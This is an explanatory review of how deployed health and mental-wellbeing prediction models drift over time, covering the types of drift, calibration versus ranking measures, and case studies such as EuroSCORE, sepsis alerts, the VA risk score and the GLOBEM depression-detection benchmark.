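# Monitoring and maintaining deployed predictive models in health and wellbeing: drift, retraining and responsibility for harm

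## What deployed predictive models do and how they go out of date

A predictive model in health care estimates the probability that a person has, or will later have, a condition or event such as sepsis during a hospital stay, an unplanned readmission, an episode of depression or a suicide attempt. A company, hospital team or researcher fits the model to the records of past patients with known outcomes. An organisation then applies it to new people, often for years, and over time these people come to differ from the past patients. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual model as fixed once built and revised only rarely, at arbitrary times, while patients, disease rates and health policies keep changing. *Drift* is any change after training that makes the data, or the link between data and outcome, differ from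 what the model learned.

A hospital's sepsis score is one example of a deployed predictive model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Software computes each patient's risk from vital signs, laboratory results and other data in the electronic record, and alerts a nurse when that risk passes a set level. The company that built the model and can change it is the *developer*. The hospital that uses it is the *deployer*. The patient, whose treatment may depend on the alert, is the affected person.

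Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, from the records company Epic Systems, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Each system had first fine-tuned the model on data from its own past patients, so organisations that deploy a model can also do part of its development.

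### How to measure a risk score

The *decision threshold* is the predicted risk at which the alert fires. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that it should be chosen on medical grounds, not to maximise a statistic. A threshold of 10% means clinicians accept up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one. If missing a case is worse than nine unnecessary interventions, the threshold should be lower.

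Once a threshold is in place, three measures describe the alerts:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags.
- *Specificity* is the share of people without the outcome whom it leaves unflagged.
- *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the proportion of alerts that are correct. If a sepsis alert has a PPV of 20%, a nurse who responds to it will find sepsis one time in five. Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a model is right among patients who do or don't have the condition, but nobody knows which group a patient belongs to when the alert fires. Van Calster and colleagues therefore consider PPV more clinically relevant.

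Two further measures need no threshold. The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Calibration* is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 people with a predicted risk of 10% go on to have the outcome. The simplest check of calibration is the *observed-to-expected ratio* (O:E), the number of outcomes that occurred divided by the number the model predicted.

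A model can rank patients well by risk and still be badly calibrated, and a hospital that tracks only the AUC, which measures ranking, will miss this. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates the risk of cancer in women with an ovarian tumour. Among 894 women its AUC was 0.91, but its O:E was 1.23, meaning there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even a woman at extreme risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery.

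In the study by Wong and colleagues, the sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37. PPV at those thresholds was between 13% and 26%, or roughly three to seven false alarms for each true one. These figures count each hospital stay once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a separate study of the same model, found an AUC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5% per stay, but 0.62 and about 4% when it counted every prediction separately. This year's figure is therefore comparable with last year's only if both count stays or both count predictions.

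### Three kinds of drift

A predictive model learns P(y|X), the probability of outcome y for a person with inputs X. In the data it learns from, the inputs have some distribution P(X) and the outcome has some frequency P(y). *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sorts drift by which of these three quantities changes between one batch of data and the next. The review reports the consensus of an expert group that the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, convened.

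*Covariate drift* is a change in P(X), the distribution of a model's inputs. It can come from clinical measurement. If an eye clinic tests vision on light boxes whose bulbs slowly dim, recorded acuity changes even though patients' eyesight has not. It can also come from behaviour, as when changes in diet or lifestyle alter the relationship between age and obesity in a population. The review also gives a hypothetical example of a model that detects early Alzheimer's disease from speech. Its developers trained it on native English speakers in one region, and in national use it flags healthy people who speak with other accents. This drift affects only some groups, and a change in such a gap between groups over time is called *fairness drift*.

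*Target drift* is a change in P(y), the distribution of the outcome. It occurs when the outcome becomes more or less common or when staff record it differently. For example, a decline in smoking reduces tobacco-related illness. Hospitals also define sepsis differently, so a patient may count as a case at one hospital but not at another.

*Concept drift* is a change in P(y|X), the probability of the outcome for people with the same inputs. New diagnostic criteria can cause it overnight. When a guideline changes the blood-sugar level that defines diabetes, patients with the same laboratory results can get a different diagnosis than before. Changes in people's behaviour can also cause it. As people got vaccinated against COVID-19, the risk of death from infection changed, and models without vaccination among their inputs could not account for the change.

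Rotalinti and colleagues count the vaccine example as target drift too, because vaccination also made the disease rarer. Changes in record-keeping can also fit more than one category. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) examines changes in when clinicians record information and what they record. Suppose doctors used to order a lactate test only for patients who worried them, and the hospital then makes the test routine. Having a result used to be a warning sign, but no longer is. The patients and their diseases are the same, yet both the recorded inputs and their relation to the outcome have changed.

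Authors also use the names differently. Rotalinti and colleagues group covariate and target drift as "data drift" and treat concept drift as a form of "model drift". Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, use "model drift" for loss of performance from any cause and call target drift "label shift". Their definitions are also stricter because they specify what must stay fixed. Covariate shift requires an unchanged P(y|X), and label shift requires an unchanged P(X|y), meaning that people with the disease look the same as before and so do people without it. Many real events fit none of these strict definitions exactly, whereas one event can fit two of the MHRA group's looser ones.

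The MHRA group lists a changed decision threshold as concept drift, which does not fit the group's own formula. Moving the threshold changes who gets an alert, and can be dangerous, but it does not change the probability of sepsis for a patient with given inputs. It is better to treat and log a threshold change as a change to the product or its use.

### Sudden, gradual and seasonal change

Rotalinti and colleagues use speed as one factor in rating how risky a drift is, and they suggest rough time scales. Abrupt drift appears within days or weeks, for instance after a new guideline or diagnostic device is introduced. Gradual drift, such as a slow change in the make-up of a population, may take five to ten years. Guan and colleagues point out that gradual drift is easier to miss because no single month looks alarming.

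Gradual change can also make a model out of date before it is deployed. Jenkins and colleagues explain that a standard model treats its whole period of data collection as one moment. If an outcome rises steadily from 4% to 8% of patients over five years, the model predicts an average risk of about 6%, which is too low by its first day of use.

Seasonal change can be mistaken for decay when different times of year are compared. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, followed a model for *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that patients catch in hospital. Because the infection rate varies with the season, they compared each month with the same month a year earlier. Yearly snapshots cannot show drift within the year. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of the US Veterans Health Administration's risk score, had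 this limitation because it used one score per patient per year, always from December.

### Changes in the world and changes in the software

A model's inputs pass through machines and programs that can change even when the model does not. Rotalinti and colleagues cite an AI system for reading breast X-rays whose recall rate, the share of women it would call back for more tests, tripled after a software update to the X-ray equipment, although the AI system itself had not changed. The conditions for this to happen again are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines in the UK and found a range of image-processing versions and settings, as well as software changes over time, but it did not measure the effect on any AI system. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a live trial of Google's mammography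 system at 12 sites, which found a shift in the data that required a new threshold. For laboratory models, *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists new reagent lots and analysers among the things that alter the data, and preprocessing code, data interfaces and software dependencies among those that alter the output.

Ötles and colleagues measured the two sources separately. They had built their infection model on a research database that receives cleaned records a day to a week late, so they needed a faster feed for live use. From July 2020 to June 2021 the model scored 26,864 hospital stays through that feed, with the results hidden from clinicians. The team then scored the same stays again using data from the research database. Because the patients were identical, any difference between the two sets of scores had to come from the data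 feed. Any difference between the research-database results for 2020–21 and those for the year before had to come from the passage of time.

The AUC was 0.778 in the earlier year. In the later year it was 0.783 with research data and 0.767 with the live feed. Ranking ability therefore did not decline with time, and the live feed lowered the AUC by 0.016, a loss small enough to be chance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better, and it reflects calibration as well as ranking. It worsened mainly with time, from 0.163 to 0.186, and rose only to 0.189 with the live feed. These results come from one model at one hospital, but they show that the main cause of a decline can depend on the measure used.

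The software faults were ordinary. The live feed failed outright on 10 of 356 days. In an interim analysis, replacing only the live medication histories with the research versions raised the AUC from 0.769 to 0.787.

### Tracing a drop in performance to its cause

If 10% of 10,000 patients have sepsis, the sepsis score described earlier, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, would correctly flag 800 of those 1,000 patients. It would also wrongly flag 900 of the other 9,000. Its positive predictive value (PPV) would therefore be 800 out of 1,700, or 47%. The table compares this with two later years in which something has changed.

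| Per 10,000 patients | At launch | Sepsis half as common | Specificity down to 79% |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sepsis | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| True alerts | 800 | 400 | 800 |
| Missed cases | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| False alerts | 900 | 950 | 1,890 |
| All alerts | 1,700 | 1,350 | 2,690 |
| PPV | 47% | 30% | 30% |

When sepsis becomes half as common, PPV falls to 30% even though sensitivity and specificity have not changed. The model still ranks patients as well as it did before. The AUC compares patients who have sepsis with patients who do not, so it does not depend on how many are in each group, as long as the mix of patients within each group stays the same.

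Calibration suffers when the share of patients with sepsis falls from 10% to 5%, because by Bayes' rule every patient's odds of sepsis shrink by the same factor, (5/95) ÷ (10/90), or about 0.47. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% now has a true risk of about 17%. Guan and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis may underestimate risk at a hospital where 20% do. Under the MHRA group's formulas, this kind of change would count as both target drift and concept drift, because P(y|X) changes along with P(y).

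The prevalence of sepsis can also halve because the hospital starts to admit more low-risk patients, which is covariate drift. If the probability of sepsis for any given set of inputs stays the same, the predicted risks remain correct and need no adjustment. The right response to a fall in prevalence therefore depends on its cause.

The last column of the table has the same PPV for a different reason. Suppose more patients now arrive after major surgery, with fevers and fast pulses that resemble sepsis, and the model has no input for surgery. The same signs now indicate a lower probability of sepsis, which is concept drift. A hospital that monitors only PPV would see 30% in both years. The AUC and the number of alerts would distinguish them, since alerts rise steeply in this case and fall in the other.

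In practice, the types of drift are seldom this distinct. The Veterans study notes that inputs probably change together; for example, when people use health care differently, their access to laboratory tests also changes. Rotalinti and colleagues warn that covariate and target drift can produce the same loss of performance as concept drift. Steady performance does not rule out drift either. In their account, covariate drift may leave a model's ranking of patients intact but still change how many cross the treatment threshold.

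Statistical tools can narrow the search for the cause of a model's decline. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests whether any subgroup has had a large drop in performance, and then whether a shift in a few particular inputs, or in their relation to the outcome, is enough to explain it. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) looks for the smallest set of inputs whose role in the model must change to recover the lost accuracy. The paper tests this method on partly synthetic data where the shifted inputs were already known, which they would not be in a hospital.

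For everyday use, the MHRA group proposes that staff first establish whether performance has fallen, then look for changes in the patients and in the quality of measurement, and then review how the outcome is defined and labelled. The group presents this as a way to rank the likely causes, not as proof of any one of them. It considers how much each cause contributes to a decline to be an open problem.

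## How hospital prediction models have changed in use

Researchers have followed some clinical models for a decade or more, and models for heart surgery have some of the longest records. EuroSCORE uses a patient's age, other illnesses, heart condition and type of surgery to estimate the risk of dying after a heart operation. According to the review *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*, EuroSCORE's developers built it in 1999 using data from 14,781 patients in eight European countries, and a version based on logistic regression followed in 2003.

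*Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery* (Hickey and colleagues, 2013) compared the deaths predicted by the logistic EuroSCORE with the deaths that occurred. Over the study period, hospital deaths fell from 4.1% to 2.8% of operations. The average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, as surgeons operated on patients with more risk factors and did proportionally fewer simple bypass operations. The observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) fell from 0.76 to 0.37, so by the end the score predicted nearly three deaths for each one that occurred. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

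The gap between predicted and observed mortality kept growing. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, a national series from 2002 to 2016, reports that the average predicted risk for patients in their seventies rose from 7.9% to 10.6% while their mortality fell from 5.1% to 3.0%. The ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E) therefore fell from 0.65 to 0.28. A surgeon who trusted the later predictions might have advised against operations that were much safer than predicted. A hospital with poor results could also have seemed good, because even an average hospital had far fewer deaths than the score predicted.

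A replacement, EuroSCORE II, came out in 2012. Jenkins and colleagues point out that this was 13 years after the original, and that an outdated model may already have caused harm by the time someone updates it. The new version ranks patients about as well as the old one, with an AUC of about 0.8 in recent studies. Its developers' main task was to correct the predicted risks. *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* reports the recent development of a EuroSCORE 3 to recalibrate the predictions again for today's patients.

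### Why calibration usually fails before ranking

Better surgery and aftercare can affect a heart surgery score in the same way as the halving of sepsis cases in the earlier example. If every patient's odds of death fall by the same factor, all the predictions become too high, but patients are still ranked in the same order of risk, and the AUC measures only that ranking.

A change can damage a model's ranking of patients by risk only if it alters their risks relative to one another, for instance by making a risk factor less important, or if it corrupts the inputs. Even then, a model with dozens of inputs can lose some information and still rank most pairs of patients correctly.

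Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, studied seven models that predict a sudden loss of kidney function in hospital. They fitted the models to admissions from 2003 at US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals and tested them on each of the next nine years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients by risk but overpredicted that risk. The overprediction closely followed changes in the rate of kidney injury.

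Other clinical models show the same contrast. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, found 15 studies that tried to protect a clinical model against change over time. Calibration got worse in all 11 studies that measured it, but ranking got worse in only 3 of 12. These counts probably exaggerate how often models fail, because the review included only studies that had applied a repair, and teams with stable models have little reason to attempt one. Four of the 15 studies also share a first author, Davis. The selection bias matters less when comparing calibration with ranking, since most of the studies measured both.

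All three studies that found worse ranking used data from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Evaluating Model Performance* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) cites earlier work on the hospital's intensive care data, in which the AUC of models predicting death dropped suddenly when the hospital changed its record system in 2008. A new record system can store the same measurement under a new name, so a model set up to use the old name no longer receives that measurement.

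### What happened during the COVID-19 pandemic

The VA uses the Care Assessment Needs score to find veterans likely to be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* followed the score in 7.2 million veterans, counting the top tenth of scores as high risk. The table gives results for scores from December of each year, with sensitivities calculated from the study's counts of true and missed cases.

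| Scores from December | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted or died within 90 days | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Sensitivity | 48% | 47% | 50% | 48% |
| PPV | 18% | 18% | 16% | 14% |

The study estimates that the fall in PPV between 2016 and 2020 corresponds to 18,288 more false positives. The score still flagged about half of the veterans who went on to be admitted or die, and its AUC was stable. The main change was that this outcome became about a fifth less common. A rule that flags the top tenth of scores flags the same number of people however rare the outcome is, so PPV also fell by about a fifth.

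The study links the decline to the pandemic, when veterans' use of clinics, hospitals and laboratory tests changed sharply. The pandemic is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because more than half of the total fall in PPV had already occurred by the December 2019 scores. The 90-day window for those scores closed in March 2020, when the pandemic had only just reached most of the United States.

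A summary statistic can hide a decline like this one. The share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit, which the VA tracks, barely changed, from 2.9% for 2018 scores to 2.8% for 2020 scores. But among the veterans who received a visit, the proportion who neither died nor were admitted within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. Some of them may well have benefited from the visit, but the measure was no longer counting the same kind of patient.

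Missing tests caused a different problem in cancer care. *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022) examined a model that prompts oncologists to discuss future care with patients at high risk of dying. Preliminary figures from 237,336 appointments at a US cancer centre show that the model flagged 34.7% of appointments before the pandemic and 28.2% in the second half of 2020, although overall mortality was similar. Its false negative rate, the share of patients who died whom it had failed to flag, rose from 41.0% to 57.5%.

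Over the same period, the share of appointments with no earlier blood test rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. The model gave these appointments an average risk of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% for those with a test. Before the pandemic, a patient without tests was probably fairly well, but during it, a sick patient might have had no tests because they had stayed at home.

Sepsis alerts, by contrast, increased. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) cite a sepsis model that a hospital had to shut down after its alert rate more than doubled during the pandemic. According to the VA study, the extra alerts from a widely used sepsis model probably disrupted care. The number of alerts alone does not show how much accuracy the model lost. Patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have identified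 people in danger, even if they did not have bacterial sepsis.

Whether a hospital would have noticed a problem depended on the measure it used. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* tested models that predicted death after surgery at one centre, where about 1% of patients died. The trade-off between PPV and sensitivity became much worse, but the AUC hardly changed in the models built with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

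### Systems in live use

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) used the logs of four systems in clinical use at a large healthcare organisation, whereas many follow-up studies run a model over stored records. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their thresholds over 18 to 24 months.

The study measured calibration by its *slope*, which is 1 in a well-calibrated model. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, because the real difference between high-risk and low-risk patients is smaller than the model predicts. Each cell below lists the values from validation before launch, the first six months of use, and the period afterwards.

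| System | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Adverse outcome after a CT or MR scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the first three months, the average slope fell by 0.08, clearly more than chance would explain, while the average AUC fell by 0.01, which could have been chance. This timing is better evidence of which measure worsened first than the size of each fall, because slope and AUC are on different scales. The scan-based system is a partial exception, since it had the largest loss of AUC and the smallest loss of slope.

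Some of the early fall may reflect the move from validation data to live data, which can lower performance on the first day. The further decline after six months is harder to explain this way. It was associated with more missing inputs and longer data delays, and much less with changes in patients' demographics. The study covered only four systems, so these associations cannot establish the cause. The systems are also anonymous, which makes the results hard for others to check. The study excluded systems that their owners retrained or adjusted, so it describes what happens to models without maintenance.

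Performance can also decline abruptly. In the breast-screening case that Rotalinti and colleagues cite, four mammography machines received the same software upgrade on different dates. The AI system would have recalled 8% to 13% of women each month before the upgrade and 24% to 39% afterwards. The jump coincided with each machine's upgrade date, which suggests that the software caused it, because a change in the women attending would not have followed those dates. The first human reader's recall rate stayed below 8% every month.

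### Which algorithms held up better

In the kidney injury study, Davis and colleagues found that overprediction grew over the years in the regression models but stayed small and stable in a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and in a neural network. Random forests and neural networks can learn that the effect of one input depends on another. A simple regression that omits these interactions can be right on average for the patients of 2003 but wrong once the mix of patients changes.

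*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis that covers the same kidney injury comparison, adds models that predict death within 30 days of admission. As with kidney injury, changes in the mix of patients had less effect on the random forest and the neural network. They also had less effect on a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which keeps the weights on the inputs small to avoid fitting noise. How a team fits a regression may therefore matter as much as the choice to use regression.

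Other data give the opposite ranking of methods, and no algorithm has yet removed the need to keep checking a model's performance. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a study of hospital readmission in which logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 on later patients, while random forests and gradient-boosted trees had slopes between 0.88 and 0.93. Guan and colleagues also cite strong evidence that five machine learning models for UK heart surgery lost performance between 2012 and 2019.

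### The claim that 91% of models degrade

Articles on monitoring often repeat that 91% of machine learning models get worse over time. One example is *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time* by Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software. The figure comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022). Their paper, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, combined 32 datasets with four kinds of model (a penalised linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network) and reported degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations.

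Only four of the 32 datasets came from health care. They covered outpatient sites of one hospital, where the models predicted how long patients would wait for an examination. Of the rest, 15 recorded flight delays at US airports, 11 recorded share prices, and two recorded the temperature and humidity in Basel. Health care therefore accounted for 16 of the 128 combinations, and none involved predicting a clinical outcome such as illness or death.

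No one had deployed the models either. For each combination, the team simulated 20,000 deployments by training a model on a year of data up to a random date and testing it on data from a random later date. They then divided the later error by the error at training time, so a result of 2 meant the mean squared error had doubled. The datasets contained no abrupt changes, and every model predicted well at first, so the results show that a good model can get worse even without abrupt changes in its data. But the paper gives no threshold for how much the error had to grow before a combination counted towards the 91%.

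Vela and colleagues found that on one dataset a neural network was accurate for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear regression stayed accurate on the same data. A model of patient traffic had almost the same error for several years, even though the data drifted downwards. They conclude that drift in the data cannot by itself explain why a model fails or show when to retrain it.

### How fast models deteriorate, and which stayed stable

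Studies of clinical models do not support a single rate of decline. Guan and colleagues report that four models predicting death in hospital, tested over two and a half years on 1.83 million Maryland discharge records, remained effective for more than a year and then gradually declined. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* summarises the same study and puts the most noticeable decline at one year. The VA score's performance did not decline significantly between 2016 and 2018, but then fell markedly within a year. Davis and colleagues therefore argue that updates should respond to periods of rapid drift and not depend only on a yearly or twice-yearly schedule.

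Cabanillas Silva and colleagues give the most detailed report of stability. They built separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at each of two German hospitals and tested all six on later patients, up to 2021. AUCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.98 and did not change significantly from year to year. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but the team found no significant loss of clinical value.

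Even so, staff at one of the hospitals would have had more alerts to deal with. The sepsis model would have raised an alert in 11.9% of stays in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, although 1.7% of stays involved sepsis in both years. Even if the model had caught every case, its PPV could have been no higher than 14% in 2018 and 10% in 2021. The increase in alerts began before the pandemic, and the researchers think it probably came from patient records growing longer, with more observations in each.

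Both findings can be true because of how the study measures clinical value. Its measure, *net benefit*, is the number of true alerts per patient minus a weighted number of false ones, where the weight is the odds of the decision threshold. The sepsis threshold at this hospital was 2.67%, which gives odds of about 0.027, so it takes about 36 extra false alerts to cancel out one true alert. Five more false alerts per 100 patients, roughly the largest increase in the study, therefore hardly change the net benefit. That weighting is reasonable if a false alert only means that a nurse takes a quick look at the patient, but less so if staff start to ignore the alerts.

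The models in this study ran on past records, and the team evaluated them at the end of each stay, when the most information was available. Several of the study's authors, including the first, work for Dedalus HealthCare, the company behind the models. The more recent *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* reports a research model for lung cancer that has no such link to a deployed product. The model had an AUC of 0.84 on later patients and stayed calibrated without adjustment, despite the pandemic. It uses only information available at diagnosis, which may protect it from later changes in how hospitals treat patients and record their care.

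These studies cannot show what share of clinical models deteriorates, because none of them drew its models at random from all those in use. It is also unclear whether failures are published more often than successes. A failure makes a more interesting paper, and several publications can cite the same one, as happened with the sepsis alerts. But a company has little reason to publicise the decline of its own product, and a hospital that never checks its model has no failure to report. Some apparent failures are not real, since a model can look wrong when staff act on its warning and prevent the outcome. A public register of deployed models, with the result of every check, would give a much better estimate than the published studies can.

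## How models of behaviour and mental wellbeing change in use

The hospital models described above mostly kept ranking patients correctly while their predicted risks became too high or too low. By contrast, many models that infer depression, stress or mood from everyday behaviour barely distinguish people with symptoms from people without when researchers test them on data from another year. Recalibration cannot fix this, because it corrects the predicted risks but not the ranking.

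Most of these models rely on *passive sensing*. A phone or wristband records movement, sleep, screen use and calls in the background, and the model estimates the user's mental state from those records. Other models use the words people post online or type into a search engine.

### Why these models are especially exposed

Habits change faster than physiology. Students in one US study took almost half as many steps a day in the springs of 2020 and 2021 as in the two springs before, because of the pandemic. A model that had learned to associate little walking with depression would have found signs of depression in many of these students. Devices also change. The same study used two wristbands, the Fitbit Flex2 and Inspire2, according to *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), and two devices may count the same night's sleep differently.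 If friends move from phone calls to a messaging app, their social contact will appear to have fallen in the call log even if they talk as much as before.

People may also behave differently once they know that software is monitoring them. A student who expects the school to scan messages can use another app, and the model then no longer receives the messages most useful for its predictions.

The outcome is also uncertain, because the "true" answer is usually a questionnaire score. The PHQ-4 asks four questions about depression and anxiety over the past two weeks and gives a total from 0 to 12. *GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) counts any total above 2 as at least mild symptoms. *A Comparative Study* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which covers traditional machine learning, deep learning and language models, counts 0 to 3 as normal. A student who scores 3 would therefore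 be classed as having at least mild symptoms in the first study but as normal in the second.

Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2026) note in *PULSE* that in some groups a person's mood predicts whether they will respond to the next prompt. A model's measured accuracy, based only on answered prompts, may therefore leave out people's worst days.

### GLOBEM: four years of student data

GLOBEM, short for Generalization of Longitudinal Behavior Modeling, is a public dataset and test platform for checking whether depression detectors work on other people and in other years. Xu and colleagues studied undergraduates at one US university for ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021. The four cohorts had 155, 218, 137 and 195 participants, but some people took part more than once, so the dataset covers 497 people. A phone app recorded location, screen use, calls and nearby Bluetooth devices, and a Fitbit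 recorded steps and sleep. About 40% of the end-of-term questionnaires and 47% of the weekly ones indicated at least mild depressive symptoms.

The team compared 18 algorithms, giving each the 28 days of data before a questionnaire. Nine were published depression detectors, eight were general methods for helping a model cope with unfamiliar data, and the last, Reorder, was the team's own. According to GetMobile (2024), a magazine on mobile computing, Reorder shuffles a student's data and trains a network both to restore the original order and to detect depression. The aim is for the network to learn patterns of behaviour that hold beyond one cohort.

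The results are in *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity. A model that gives everyone the same answer scores 0.5. The table shows four of the 18 algorithms, including the best one in each test.

| Algorithm | Same students, later weeks | A year left out of training | Across the start of the pandemic | Returning students, another year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association rules with boosting | 0.691 | 0.502 | 0.519 | 0.494 |
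| Separate models per sensor, combined | 0.649 | 0.536 | 0.528 | 0.545 |
| Reorder | 0.626 | 0.547 | 0.525 | 0.573 |
| Logistic regression on location and screen use | 0.557 | 0.536 | 0.519 | 0.565 |

The algorithm with the best result within a year did no better than chance on a year it had not trained on. Even Reorder's score of 0.547 is of little practical use. If its errors were evenly split, it would correctly classify about 55% of students with symptoms and 55% of those without. The logistic regression's accuracy barely fell, but it was already low.

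The first column is an easy test, because the model has already trained on earlier weeks from the same students and can learn who usually scores high. Some of the drop in the second column therefore comes from testing on new people rather than from the passage of time. The last column separates these two effects better because it covers the same students in another year, but most algorithms still scored close to 0.5. Xu and colleagues see a relative advantage for returning students and suggest that change within a person may be easier to handle than differences between people. The advantage is small, and the results for this group varied more between runs of the test.

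The cohorts differed enough that a simple classifier trained on 100 students could identify the year a day's data came from with 91% accuracy. Putting each student's data on a common scale reduced the differences between cohorts but did not remove them. Some links with depression kept the same direction in all four years, including those with shorter sleep and more phone use at night, but these correlations were weak, with the strongest only a little above 0.1.

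Make4all's *Cross-Dataset Generalization for Human Behavior Modeling* describes an earlier comparison by the same group, which tested 19 algorithms on data from two universities over two years. It too found much lower accuracy across datasets than within them. But the labels for one university in one year came from another model that was right only 74.5% of the time, so wrong labels could explain part of the drop in accuracy in any test that used them.

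### Harm to subgroups and in changed settings

Even when a model's average performance is near chance, its errors can be larger for some groups. Zhang, Das Swain and colleagues (2024), in *Illuminating the Unseen*, tested eight of the GLOBEM depression detectors on all four cohorts. They compared accuracy, missed cases and false alarms by gender, race, immigration status, sexual orientation and whether a student was the first in the family to attend college. Too few students had a disability to test that group.

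Every detector performed unequally for at least one group, but no detector was consistently fair or unfair across the years. The team found fewer gaps in the 2020 data and suspects that the pandemic affected everyone so strongly that other differences mattered less. A fairness check from that spring would have been a poor indicator of how fair the detectors were in other years.

The size of these gaps is hard to judge. The entries in the paper's results table are labelled as adjusted p-values, but nearly all are multiples of 0.01 between 0.01 and 0.05. These look like the cut-offs the statistical correction sets for five comparisons, which do not show how strong the evidence was for each gap.

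The team then tried to close the gap in missed cases for first-generation students by giving a detector each student's first-generation status as an input. This removed the gap, but fairness by gender and sexual orientation appeared to get worse. None of the nine papers behind these detectors described a plan for maintaining the data or the model.

The same researchers examined how changes of setting affect a model that estimates pupils' engagement in class from wristband and indoor climate data. Its squared error for emotional engagement was 0.63 when pupils were comfortable with the room temperature and 0.82 when they wanted it cooler. The study had only 23 pupils at one private school and made many comparisons, so this result needs repeating. It does suggest that a model can fail in ways that a check by gender or race would miss.

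### Personal models and language models in 2026

Newer data show the same decline. *EmoPhone* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) followed three yearly groups of students at a Korean university from 2020 to 2022, collecting 53,139 brief self-reports of mood and stress from 282 people. The best models had an average AUC of 0.598 on later data from the same people, 0.568 on new people in the same year and 0.542 on data from another year. Methods designed to adapt to new data did not beat ordinary tree-based models. The researchers warn against attributing the last drop to time alone, because they also cut the number of daily prompts from 15 to 10 and added keystroke data from the second year.

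One response is to fit the model to the individual. Feng and colleagues used up to five years of phone data from 215 students at Dartmouth College to forecast symptom severity a week ahead. The importance of one input, time spent on foot, ranged from 0.02 for one student to 0.98 for another. Giving deep learning models a learned code for each student raised the macro-F1 score, which weights all four severity levels equally, by more than 0.3. The gain was greatest for severe symptoms.

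That is a large improvement, but the test used the last fifth of each student's records. A model given the student's identity can do well by learning that person's usual severity. It has no such history for a new user, and the test does not show how long the code stays valid after training ends.

Using language models is one way to avoid training on a single cohort. In *OAK-Mind*, Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used several agents built on GPT-5.4, each with a summary of research on sleep, activity, mobility or phone use. Given a student's first depression score, the agents compared two periods at least 50 days apart and classified the score as improved, unchanged or worse. With three possible answers, chance is 0.33.

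| Change in depression score, balanced accuracy | GLOBEM | College Experience (Dartmouth) |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier language-model prompt | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Best trained model | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| OAK-Mind | 0.57 | 0.52 |

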